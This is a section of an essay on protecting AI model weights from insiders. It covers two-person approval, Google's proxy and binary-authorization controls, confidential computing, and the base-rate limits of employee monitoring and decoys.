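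Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether acting with others makes people dishonest. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes a well-known dice game by Weisel and Shalvi, in which pairs who profited from matching reports lied far more than people playing for themselves, and a later replication that found a smaller effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered studies that found no credible evidence that feeling committed to another person increases dishonesty. Andrighetto and colleagues let cheats betray each other, as real accomplices can. Their players collaborated well only when everyone's past behaviour was public. With less information, they tended to betray each other, and people who cheated more when alone were less trustworthy partners.

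Schickora's percentages are not a forecast for engineers. Most participants in such games are students playing for a few euros, and his earned about 14 euros on average. They are anonymous, they face no risk of dismissal or prison, and their instructions avoid any mention of corruption. The experimenter also supplies the accomplice and pays both officials, whereas an engineer's approver normally gains nothing from a theft and can report it. These differences probably make collusion look easier than it is. The small rewards have the opposite effect, since a foreign government could offer a sum that no experiment can match.

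The setting may matter more than whether the participants are students. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) gave finance professionals and students the chance to take money from 16 other people, either alone or in pairs. After accounting for age, sex and similar factors, they found no robust difference in honesty between professionals and students, or between individuals and pairs.

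None of these games covers what is probably the most common failure, in which an honest approver has too many requests to review them properly. A thief can then get approval without an accomplice by submitting a request that looks like all the others.

### A rule on paper and a rule in software

The NSA's two-person rule depended on people to lock a rack, wait for a colleague, or ask someone to leave. People follow such rules less carefully when they are tired or in a hurry, and a manager at headquarters can't easily tell. When software enforces the rule, the storage system doesn't release a file until a second person approves. Google has built controls of this kind for its production systems. These controls also keep records automatically, so a company that grants every privilege through one system could have answered the auditors' question about numbers in minutes.

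Software also makes the rule cheaper. Schneier warns in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs, which is true if the second person has to stand in the room. With software, the second person only has to review each request. If 50 engineers each make two sensitive requests a day and a careful review takes five minutes, the reviews take 500 minutes a day, which is roughly the work of one extra employee rather than 50. At 40 requests per engineer, the company would need about 20 extra employees or, more likely, would get careless reviews. The rule should therefore cover only a few rare actions.

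Like egress limits and signed builds, approval software is only as strong as the limits on its administrators. An engineer who can add an approver, or restore an old backup of the weights somewhere the check doesn't apply, can still act alone. Changes to the rule therefore also need a second person's approval. Emergencies are harder because a service can fail at 3 a.m., when nobody is available to approve the repair. A company can allow an override that alerts several people at once and expires within hours. Without an override, engineers will probably keep some standing access in reserve, and the company may not know who has it.

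## Google's production systems: approval by a second person and removal of human access

Google has probably published the fullest account of software that prevents engineers from acting alone on live systems. Ding stole from Google, but he copied documents that he could open on his laptop, and these controls protect the machines that run Google's services. Most of what outsiders know about the controls comes from Google's own technical papers (last updated in 2024), conference talks, and *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by its engineers Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020). Outsiders have no public audit like the NSA inspector general's to compare with these descriptions.

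### Why Google did not just cut the number of engineers

The Twitter cases are a reason to give access to as few people as possible, but a service that runs day and night needs a fairly large team. In the talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) put a healthy on-call team at 14 people. They assume two sites with two people on call at a time, each on call a third of the time, so each site needs six people plus one spare. A company with 100 such services would have 1,400 people with potentially dangerous access.

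If each engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is about 1.4 per cent for one team and 75 per cent for all 1,400 engineers. Even if choosing people more carefully made each engineer ten times less likely to cause one, the chance across all 1,400 would still be 13 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to theft, although nobody knows how likely each engineer might be to steal something. Google kept its large teams and reduced what each member could do without a colleague's approval.

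### How an engineer changes a live system

Google calls its approach Zero Touch Prod, "prod" being short for production. Every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an emergency route that leaves a record.

Engineers traditionally repaired a server by opening a shell, which let them run almost any command on it. It is hard to limit what someone does in a shell, or to work out afterwards what they did. Google has replaced most shell access with "safe proxies", programs that pass only permitted commands from engineers to servers.

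Google describes a proxy, called the Tool Proxy, that runs commands for engineers. An engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front of it. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a group allowed to make it. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits until someone from a second group approves it. It then runs the command and returns the result. Google also set its servers to refuse direct administrative connections except in emergencies, so that engineers cannot routinely bypass the proxy. Proxies can also limit the rate of changes, so that a mistaken restart command does not reach every machine at once.

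Restricting the commands makes multi-party authorization much more useful. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues argue in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the book, that someone who approves one narrow action can be confident about what will happen. If the request is for general administrator access, the approver has to guess what the requester will do with it. Google explains in its description of its production services that harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, need no approval, but commands that delete data or shut down a service do. Exempting harmless commands also keeps the number of requests low enough for people to read them.

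The proxies need maintenance, a mistake in their rules can grant too much access, and a broken proxy can lock engineers out when a service needs repair. The engineers who run a proxy also gain power over everything behind it. Czapiński and Wolafka address this by putting those engineers behind another proxy.

When a repair needs commands that nobody anticipated, Google grants temporary access, which it calls access on demand. Eligible engineers have no special permissions until they request them, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The permissions usually expire in less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. Barrett and colleagues recommend requiring a ticket number that software can look up, because engineers can type any excuse into a free-text box.

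A few teams that work on the lowest layers of Google's infrastructure still use shells, with a colleague's approval. Google allows engineers to act alone only in the rare case that they are locked out of the system and need to get back in. It stores the keys for this emergency access offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session whenever anyone uses them.

### Running only reviewed code

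An engineer who cannot type a forbidden command could still write a program that does the same thing. To prevent this, Google checks programs before they start, as its paper *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains. Borg is the system that assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres.

At least one engineer other than the author first reviews the code. A locked-down build system then turns it into a runnable program and signs a record of the source files and settings it used. Borg receives the program in a standard package and runs it under a service identity, which other services check before they send data.

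Borg issues the credentials for that identity only if the program and its settings satisfy the service's policy. Even an engineer who is allowed to start programs therefore can't start an unreviewed one that reads users' data. The engineer can't quietly relax the policy either, because changing it also requires review. Google rechecks running programs at least once a day and keeps their source code for at least 18 months.

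This goes further than the signed builds that might have exposed the altered files at ByteDance. A signature alone shows that the build system produced a program, while Google's record also shows which source code went into it. In *Deploying Code*, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues give the example of a build system misconfigured to accept code from any location. It would sign a malicious program like any other, but the live system could still reject the program because its record lists the wrong source.

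In an emergency, engineers can override the check and run unreviewed code. They must give a reason, and the system saves a reference to the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may use overrides, and say that they must be rare enough for auditors to tell an attack from ordinary use.

Google also makes an exception for machine learning code, and this one matters more to an AI company. Google says that human review before deployment does not suit the "iterative development" of such code and that it uses other controls there, but it does not describe them. Review is difficult in this setting because a researcher may try dozens of slightly different training programs in a week and would not want to wait for a colleague each time.

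For ordinary software, Google runs unreviewed programs on development machines separate from the services that hold sensitive data. Experiments on a leading model do not fit this division because they combine unreviewed code with some of the company's most valuable data. Google's approach is therefore likely to give less protection to a model still in training than to a finished model that serves users.

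### Repairing a server that holds a checkpoint

Google does not explain in these papers how it stores its models' weights. The following hypothetical example shows how its published controls would apply to the repair of a storage server that holds part of a checkpoint. At 3 a.m., one of the server's disks starts returning errors.

1. Monitoring software opens a ticket and alerts the engineer on call.
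2. She asks the proxy for the disk's error counts. This command only reads the machine's condition, so it runs at once. The proxy logs her name, the time, the command and the ticket.
3. She asks to move the server's data to healthy machines. A safety check confirms that enough copies of each file will remain. Because the command could destroy data, a second engineer has to approve it. The storage system moves the encrypted files, and she never opens them.
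4. The disk stops responding, and no listed command helps. She requests a shell on this one server for two hours. Her colleague checks the reason against the ticket and approves, and the system records the session.
5. A technician replaces the disk. Google encrypts stored data, disables unneeded ports and encloses some racks in locked cabinets with alarms. If a cabinet alarm and an opened machine together suggest an attack, software can wipe sensitive data and cut the rack off from the network. Google also tracks drives by barcode and has failed ones erased and destroyed.
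6. The engineer's team later reviews the shell session and asks whether the proxy should have a command for this repair.

The same controls affect a thief, a saboteur and an outsider with a stolen account differently.

| Who | Where the controls stop them | How they might get through |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who wants to steal the checkpoint | No listed command copies it out, and the disk holds only encrypted data | A colleague approves a shell for a believable reason, on a machine that can decrypt the files |
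| An engineer who wants to ruin it | Deletion needs approval, and the safety check protects the last copies | The damage looks like the fault under repair, or comes from training code that nobody reviewed |
| An outsider using an engineer's account | Sensitive commands need a second person | The outsider controls a second account, or the request looks routine |

The shell in step 4 is the weakest point for theft, because a real fault gives a dishonest engineer an excellent excuse to request it. If the storage server holds the decryption keys, an engineer approved to use the shell may be able to read everything on the server, including the weights. It is much safer to release the keys only to the approved training program, running on other machines under its own identity.

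Stolen accounts are another problem. Barrett and colleagues point out that approvers generally use the same kind of company-managed computer as requesters, so an attacker who can take over one computer may be able to take over several. They suggest also requiring the requester to confirm risky actions on a hardened phone. This can expose an attacker who is using the engineer's computer, but it does not stop a dishonest engineer from confirming a harmful action.

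### The 13 per cent estimate

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, staff decided which kinds of outage were relevant, read a sample of the reports that engineers write after outages, and extrapolated from the sample to the rest.

The figure is a retrospective judgement rather than a measured fall in outages. The slides do not give the sample size or a margin of error, and the people who promoted the project helped present its benefits. The figure is still believable, because typing the wrong cluster's name and pasting the wrong command are common mistakes, and a proxy that checks the command would catch some of them.

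The 13 per cent estimate applies to outages, and the controls might stop a different share of thefts or sabotage. That share could be much higher, because many insiders act alone and the controls specifically target people acting alone. It could also be lower, because a thief, unlike someone who makes a typing error, looks for a way around the proxy. Google's public descriptions do not include the number of attacks the controls have stopped.

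The estimate is better evidence about cost. Czapiński and Wolafka say the expected savings from fewer outages were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system, though they give no amounts. If so, a company could justify most of this work on reliability grounds and get the protection against insiders at little extra cost. The calculation may be less favourable for a young AI company, which would have to build tools that Google already had.

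### How much reviewers catch

Google concedes that manual code reviews will not find every issue, and experimental evidence supports this. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. The developers knew they were looking for security flaws, which an ordinary reviewer may not be thinking about.

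In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review code containing a vulnerability. Telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect it. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. A company could apply this cheaply by assigning one reviewer to each sensitive change solely to look for harm.

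Neither experiment tested reviewers against a colleague trying to deceive them. The flaws resembled ordinary mistakes, whereas a saboteur can choose a flaw that is hard to see and describe the change as routine. Reviewers would therefore probably catch deliberate sabotage less often. But a company's own reviewers know their code much better than hired strangers do, and can ask the author why a change is necessary.

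The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, shows how patient such a person can be. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions with a backdoor. An engineer at Microsoft discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than normal. Part of the malicious code was in the released packages but not in the public source repository, so a system that built only from reviewed source would have left that part out. The rest was in test files in the repository, where reviewers had not recognised it.

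Problems are harder to detect in long reviews. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers who read faster than roughly 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average, and the company recommended stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The study was not a controlled experiment, and simple code is quicker to read and likely to contain fewer defects. But if 400 lines an hour is about right, a 4,000-line change takes ten hours to review properly, and few engineers will spend that long on a colleague's work.

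AI has made the volume of code a bigger problem. Gekker and colleagues report that AI generated about half of Google's new code by early 2026. AI also complicates approval by a second person. If an engineer tells an AI agent to write a change and then approves it, the records may show an author and a reviewer even though only one person made any decision. A company should therefore treat an agent and the engineer directing it as a single party.

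Reviewers of routine requests may also miss a malicious one because they almost never see one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading an access request is a different task, so these percentages do not apply to it. But reviewers are probably also more likely to miss malicious requests when they are rare, and such requests are surely much rarer than one in a hundred.

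Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting false images of weapons, and an AI company could do the same for approvers with false requests. This would also measure how often approvers catch bad requests, a figure missing from Google's publications. If approvers rejected 42 of 60 planted requests, the company could estimate their detection rate at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 58 to 80 per cent. The planted requests would have to be realistic, or the estimate would be too high to be useful.

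Social pressure can lead reviewers to approve a request even when they have spotted a problem. Barrett and colleagues mention engineers who feel unable to refuse a manager or someone standing over their desk. They propose letting approvers report a request to a security team afterwards, or having that team check a share of all approvals. Adkins, Valchev and colleagues add in *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability* that reviewers must be free to decline requests they don't understand, and that nobody should be exempt because of seniority.

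Google has teams review their own emergency access afterwards, because close colleagues can notice when someone keeps opening a system without needing to. A central team looks for patterns across teams. But Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record shell sessions, and that even a complete transcript may be hard to follow. A review the next morning may also come too late to prevent the theft of weights.

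### Computers that their operators cannot read

Approval reduces the number of people who look inside a machine, but somebody still can. Another approach is to build machines whose operators cannot read the data on them, even during repairs. Ordinary encryption does not achieve this because a computer needs direct access to a model's weights to use them, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference.

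Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is probably the best-known large system designed this way. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. The servers have no remote shell, send out only pre-specified logs, and do not keep the request after answering. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

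Apple's engineers therefore cannot log in to a malfunctioning server to investigate, even in an emergency. They have to diagnose it from limited information and replace its software. Losing that access is a serious drawback, though Apple had the advantage of designing the chips, servers and phones together. The system protects users' requests from Apple and was not meant to hide the weights from Apple's staff. But an AI company could use much the same design to protect weights, at least on the servers that handle users' requests.

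### Confidential computing on AI chips

Most AI companies buy or rent their chips, so they depend on the manufacturers' confidential computing features. The chip runs a program in a protected area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator should be able to read. The company stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a separate service. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the hardware. This signed statement is called an attestation. The key service sends the decryption key into the protected area only if the hash matches one on a list of approved programs.

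This closes the gap left by the hypothetical fix. An engineer with shell access to the machine could restart the program or turn the machine off, but could not copy the weights from its memory. If she ran her own program instead, the hash would change and the key service would not release the key.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports 98 per cent of normal performance with the protection on. At that rate, a company using 10,000 chips would need about 200 more to do the same work. But the figure comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and the slowdown may be greater when a model runs across many machines that must encrypt what they send one another. Engineers also lose some of their usual ways to find faults, and the figure doesn't include that loss.

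The immaturity of confidential computing may be a bigger obstacle than its speed. Gekker and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all endorsed it in published documents, and that major cloud providers offer it, but they describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Manufacturers have no common format for attestations, and most current work concerns running finished models rather than training them.

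Support for confidential computing also varies between chips, which matters because an insider would naturally choose the least protected copy of the weights. According to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs did not yet support it, while Anthropic was training and running models on TPUs as well as on Amazon and NVIDIA chips.

Physical access remains a weakness even on supported chips. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors and showed that an attacker could use them to forge attestations, including for NVIDIA's confidential computing. The manufacturers do not promise protection against these physical attacks. Confidential computing protects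 much better against a remote administrator than against a skilled technician with time alone beside the machine, so the locked racks are still necessary.

### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores a model's weights and does all the computing with them internally. It would take in prompts and return answers. The device would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that someone could use to copy the weights. A fixed circuit would connect the weight storage to the part that does the arithmetic. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case, the device would erase its secrets.

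Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. Those devices perform a few simple operations, whereas a similar module for model weights would need roughly the computing power of a leading AI chip. Such a module is attractive because it has fewer parts to trust. Even the best confidential computing systems rely on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

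No company has such a module ready for use. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing the necessary resistance to tampering by a powerful state would take 18 months to four years, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent slowdown would require about 11 per cent more hardware for the same output, which could cost a leading developer billions of dollars. That might still be reasonable for the most dangerous models.

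The module would not stop distillation, and it would need a safe way to receive new weights and software updates. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes dividing whole data centres into separate zones, with one-way data links and mathematically verified rules for exchanges between zones. Like the module, this design is for running trained models, so it does not protect the checkpoints that a training run produces.

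### Who writes and signs the code

All these designs still let someone decide which software is acceptable, so removing the administrators' access concentrates the risk in a smaller group. An attestation, like a signed build, shows only that someone approved the program. If the engineers who write the software can also sign it, two or three of them could approve a version that sends the weights elsewhere, and every machine would accept it as genuine.

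A company can divide that power too, for instance by requiring three of five key holders to sign each release. If each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being willing to sign a malicious version, the chance that at least three would is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{5-k} \approx 0.00001$$

or about one in 100,000, against one in 100 for a single signer. Independence is a generous assumption for five colleagues on one team. It would be more reasonable if some of the five worked in another department or another organization. The calculation also ignores honest signers who approve bad code because they don't understand it, and that is probably the greater danger.

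Apple addresses this differently, with a public log. Apple could still sign malicious server software, but iPhones would not use it unless it appeared in the log, where researchers could find it. An AI company that doesn't want to publish the software that runs its best models could instead show it to a few outside inspectors and have the key service accept only releases they have seen.

Training is harder to protect in this way because researchers need to examine an unfinished model to understand why it is failing, and they change the code constantly. Barring everyone from reading the weights would stop much of their work, and requiring outsiders to inspect every change would severely slow it. For the foreseeable future, some engineers and researchers will probably be able to read a model's weights while the company is still building it.

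## Monitoring staff: what detection can and cannot find

As long as some engineers can read a model's weights, a company has to notice when one of them misuses that permission. Most large employers already record much of what staff do on company systems, a practice called user activity monitoring. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads for nineteen months before anyone looked at them. Collecting such records is much easier than picking out the few that deserve a person's attention from millions of harmless ones.

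### How records become alerts

Software on each laptop typically records logins, websites, emails, plugged-in drives and the files the user opens or copies. Servers keep their own logs, and badge readers at doors record entries. Some employers also use cameras, location trackers or keyloggers, which record every keystroke (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*). The company usually gathers the logs in a central system, where software checks them for signs of misuse.

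The simplest monitoring software applies fixed rules, such as an alert whenever someone copies more than 10 gigabytes to a portable drive. Rules are easy to explain, but they miss anything their writers did not anticipate, and engineers with unusual jobs set them off constantly. Security teams respond by writing exceptions. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), these exceptions accumulate and persist. An insider whose activity falls under an old exception will not trigger the rule.

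Anomaly detectors instead score how far someone's activity departs from normal. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) trains a separate model of past behaviour for each role and compares people with colleagues in similar jobs. It also lowers the score of activity that follows a regular pattern, which should prevent many false alarms but would also help a thief who copied the same amount every day.

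*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu in which several language models vote on whether a log record is suspicious, with more weight given to models that did well in earlier tests. The system passes serious cases to security staff and has cut the number of logs they have to review by about 90 per cent. This figure does not show how many insiders the system caught or missed.

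Another method trains a language model on ordinary working days written out as text. The model then reads a new day and predicts each word or word fragment $x_t$ from those before it. The anomaly score is its average surprise over the $n$ fragments:

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A high score means only that the day was hard to predict, which is not evidence of misconduct. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) found that such scores partly reflected who the worker was, because the text being scored included profile lines about the worker's job and personality as well as the day's activity. When the detector compared an insider's bad days with the same person's normal days, it ranked the bad day as more suspicious 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This rose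 to 85 per cent when the score ignored the profile lines.

### The invented company behind most of the research

Companies almost never publish logs of real insiders, so most researchers test their detectors on Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset, in which everyone is fictional. Glasser and Lindauer built it for a US defence research programme and describe their method in *Bridging the Gap*. They simulated an organization whose staff had friends, departments, interests, personalities and varying job satisfaction, then generated about 500 days of logins, emails, web visits and file use. Events affected one another in simple ways. For example, losing colleagues to layoffs made people less satisfied, and dissatisfied people became less punctual.

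They then added insiders from scenarios they had written with counter-intelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee angry about layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox. In another, a system administrator uses a keylogger to steal a supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to the whole company.

The number of insiders varies greatly between versions of the dataset.

| Version | Staff | Malicious insiders | Insiders per 1,000 staff |
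|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | about 50 |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 1.25 |

In version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, 7 per cent of staff are malicious, an unrealistically high share for a company. Even so, malicious actions are rare. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 7,316 among 32.8 million, or about one in 4,500. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2, while less than a quarter used 6.2. They call the result a "performance bubble". They also found that researchers rarely report how long detection took or how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider.

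Detectors score much worse when the test is closer to real conditions. Li and colleagues' system caught about 99 per cent of malicious records in versions 4.2 and 5.2, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent, but they had first cut the ordinary records to fewer than 20,000. Results also depended heavily on the language model, and one that they tried wrongly flagged 64 per cent of ordinary records in version 4.2. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026), 46 per cent of the test samples were malicious, and all the samples came from the logs of known insiders. The researchers acknowledge that their precision, the share of alerts that are right, does not reflect how rare malicious activity is in the full dataset.

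On version 6.2, which has only five insiders, *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) reports catching at most 28.3 per cent before data left the company, with false positives below 1.6 per cent. Each insider is 20 per cent of the total, so the 28.3 per cent must be an average over several runs or a count of something other than people. Two rival detectors caught almost nothing in time, including one built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites 96.61 per cent accuracy on a mixture of CERT versions for another transformer detector, from *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right about 3,995 of the 4,000 people in version 6.2, or 99.9 per cent.

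A detector that scores well on invented staff may do worse on real ones. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real logs, so they chose most of their dataset's settings ad hoc, and the real data their programme later used was much messier. They warn that the dataset can show whether a detector finds the behaviour they scripted, but not whether real insiders behave that way. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes a later Carnegie Mellon project that avoided part of this problem by inserting fictional malicious acts into the records of real users.

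In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five experts to rate the realism of log entries out of 5. Entries from the simulated CERT dataset averaged 1.78, while records from a competition between student teams averaged 4.25. The researchers then trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on three other simulated companies, each with 20 AI-driven employees. Three of the detectors flagged everything. A detector that fails on a different simulation will probably also fail in a real office.

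Detection would be even harder at an AI company. The people in CERT do not run training clusters, and a storage engineer who moves terabytes at 3 a.m. is often doing routine work. Stolen accounts also complicate detection. Flynt tested ten language models on a simulated attack in which someone gained access to an employee's account through a phone call, much as the hackers did at Twitter in 2020. The weaker models noticed the attack but misclassified the victim. Models that were equally good at identifying threats also differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms.

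### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate, meaning how common malicious insiders are among all staff, limits even a very good detector. Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff and one malicious insider a year. Its detector catches an insider 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest staff each year. The share of flagged people who are guilty is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 4{,}999} \approx 1.8\%$$

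or about 50 honest people for each 0.9 guilty ones.

A yearly false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also very optimistic. A detector that runs every working day scores each person about 250 times a year. To flag only 1 per cent of honest staff in a year, it could wrongly flag each of them on just one working day in 25,000. If it wrongly flagged them on 2 per cent of days, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and flag over 99 per cent of honest staff at least once a year.

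This calculation is a good argument against punishing people because of an alert, but a weaker one against monitoring. Fifty-one flags a year is about one a week, which a single investigator could manage. Each flag also raises the probability of guilt nearly ninetyfold, from 0.02 to 1.8 per cent. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 62 per cent of the people flagged by both would be guilty. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both checks may flag an honest engineer who works unusual hours.

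Watching fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but does not by itself make each alert more reliable. The next table starts with the same company, then narrows to the 50 people who can read the weights. The second and third rows assume that insiders are as common in this group as elsewhere. The last two rows assume a rule that flags only bulk copying of weights outside approved programs, and that honest staff trigger at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year.

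| What the company watches | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that 5,000 staff do | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Everything that the 50 people do | 0.009 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Only their bulk copying of weights | 0.009 | 0.05 | 15% |
| The same, if one insider in ten is in this group and tries to copy the weights | 0.09 | 0.05 | 64% |

Detection improves when monitoring targets an action that honest staff almost never take and thieves have to take. This works unusually well for weights, since nobody needs a terabyte of them on a laptop. The same monitoring would have missed the documents Ding took, and would miss a saboteur or a recorder behind a television.

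Monitoring is also more accurate when it focuses on people who are leaving. Gelman and colleagues cite an estimate by DTEX, which sells monitoring software, that 15 per cent of departing employees take sensitive intellectual property. If that is right and the detector had its original error rates, 94 per cent of its alerts about departing employees would be correct. DTEX benefits from a high estimate, and many of these people probably kept some of their own work rather than anything a rival would pay for. But an extra check on the logs of people who resign takes little work, and it would have exposed Ding's uploads before his flight even without the tip.

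### How companies actually find out

People have often noticed insiders' wrongdoing before software did. In a 2004 study of 23 insider incidents at banks and other financial firms, researchers from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme found that people with no responsibility for security, many of them customers, had discovered 61 per cent of the incidents. System logs were more useful for working out afterwards who was responsible. In a 2012 study of 80 fraud cases, the CERT programme found that detection came an average of 32 months after a fraud began, usually through an audit, a customer's complaint or a colleague's suspicion. Because fraud often consists of many small thefts, this delay is a poor guide to how long someone could copy weights undetected.

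Verizon's 2024 breach report attributed 35 per cent of breaches to people inside the organization, but nearly three-quarters of those were mistakes. Monitoring will therefore mostly find people who made mistakes, which is useful as long as the company does not treat them as spies.

The recent technology cases look much like the older ones. A tip exposed Ding, foreign intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah, and an engineer inspecting a faulty machine found the altered files at ByteDance. Teixeira's colleagues saw what he was doing months before his arrest. These examples probably make monitoring look worse than it is, because a company that stops a theft early may dismiss the employee without making the case public.

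### In time, or only afterwards

To prevent a theft of weights, an alert has to reach someone who can act before the copy is complete. A detector that scores each day after it ends cannot do this on a fast connection, which can carry the weights out in minutes. An egress limit can stretch the same theft to 100 days. If each day of copying has an independent chance $q$ of leading someone to investigate, the probability of detection within $n$ days is

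$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the chance $q$ of noticing a theft on any given day is only 3 per cent, the company has a 95 per cent chance of noticing one that takes 100 days. This assumes that the days are independent, which is optimistic because a detector that misses the transfer on Monday may well miss it on Tuesday. Still, slowing the thief down is probably a more reliable way to improve detection than buying a better detector.

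An alert can also automatically block the action until someone checks it. Blocking is reasonable when the action is copying weights, because a false alarm delays an engineer by an hour or so. It would be intolerable with a general anomaly detector that stopped 100 people a day.

Detection after the fact helps much less with theft than with sabotage. A company cannot take back stolen weights, although it can prosecute the thief and warn others. If an engineer has corrupted a training run, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint, as long as it kept one from before the tampering and knows when the tampering began.

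### Deterrence and decoys

Monitoring may also discourage people from trying. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime more than a harsher punishment does. Staff therefore need to know that the company watches access to the weights, though not exactly how. Deterrence should work best on an employee with a career to lose, and worst on someone like Alzabarah, who flew home the day after managers confronted him.

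Heavy-handed responses could backfire. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* assumes that repeated restrictions make a disgruntled employee feel worse off and more willing to take risks. That is plausible, but it is a modeling assumption, not a finding about real staff.

Decoys partly avoid the base-rate problem. A decoy is a file that looks valuable but nobody needs, such as a fake checkpoint with a tempting name, so opening it is suspicious in itself. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) analyses how many decoys to place and how much evidence to require before accusing anyone. Even when an insider is almost certain to be caught eventually, more decoys can shorten the time they have to do harm. The best amount of evidence to require depends on how bad it is to miss an insider compared with accusing an honest employee.

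Suppose a company places ten decoys, an honest employee has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of opening each one by accident, and an insider exploring the system has a 30 per cent chance of opening each one.

| Decoys opened before an alert | Honest staff flagged, out of 5,000 | Chance of catching the insider |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 97% |
| Two | about 1 | 85% |

Requiring someone to open a second decoy before raising an alert removes nearly all the false alarms and only modestly reduces detection. Real results would be less clear-cut, partly because an engineer's AI agent may open every file in a folder while searching for something else. Decoys also work poorly against the storage engineers who know where the real weights are.

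### Privacy, trust and whistleblowers

US law mostly requires employers to tell staff about monitoring rather than to avoid it. Gelman and colleagues describe a Maine law, enacted in 2026, that requires employers to give notice of monitoring and its purpose and to mention it in job interviews. The law also limits surveillance in employees' homes. New York also requires advance notice, and Illinois bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts. California's consumer privacy law, which matters more to companies in San Francisco, has covered employees' data since 2023.

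European regulators have been stricter. France fined Amazon's warehouse business €32 million for how it tracked workers through their handheld scanners, and a German authority fined the clothing chain H&M about €35 million for keeping records of employees' health and family problems. These cases concerned productivity and private life, so they don't rule out logging who reads a model's weights. But a company could risk similar fines if it combined security logs with medical, financial or family information to predict which employees might betray it.

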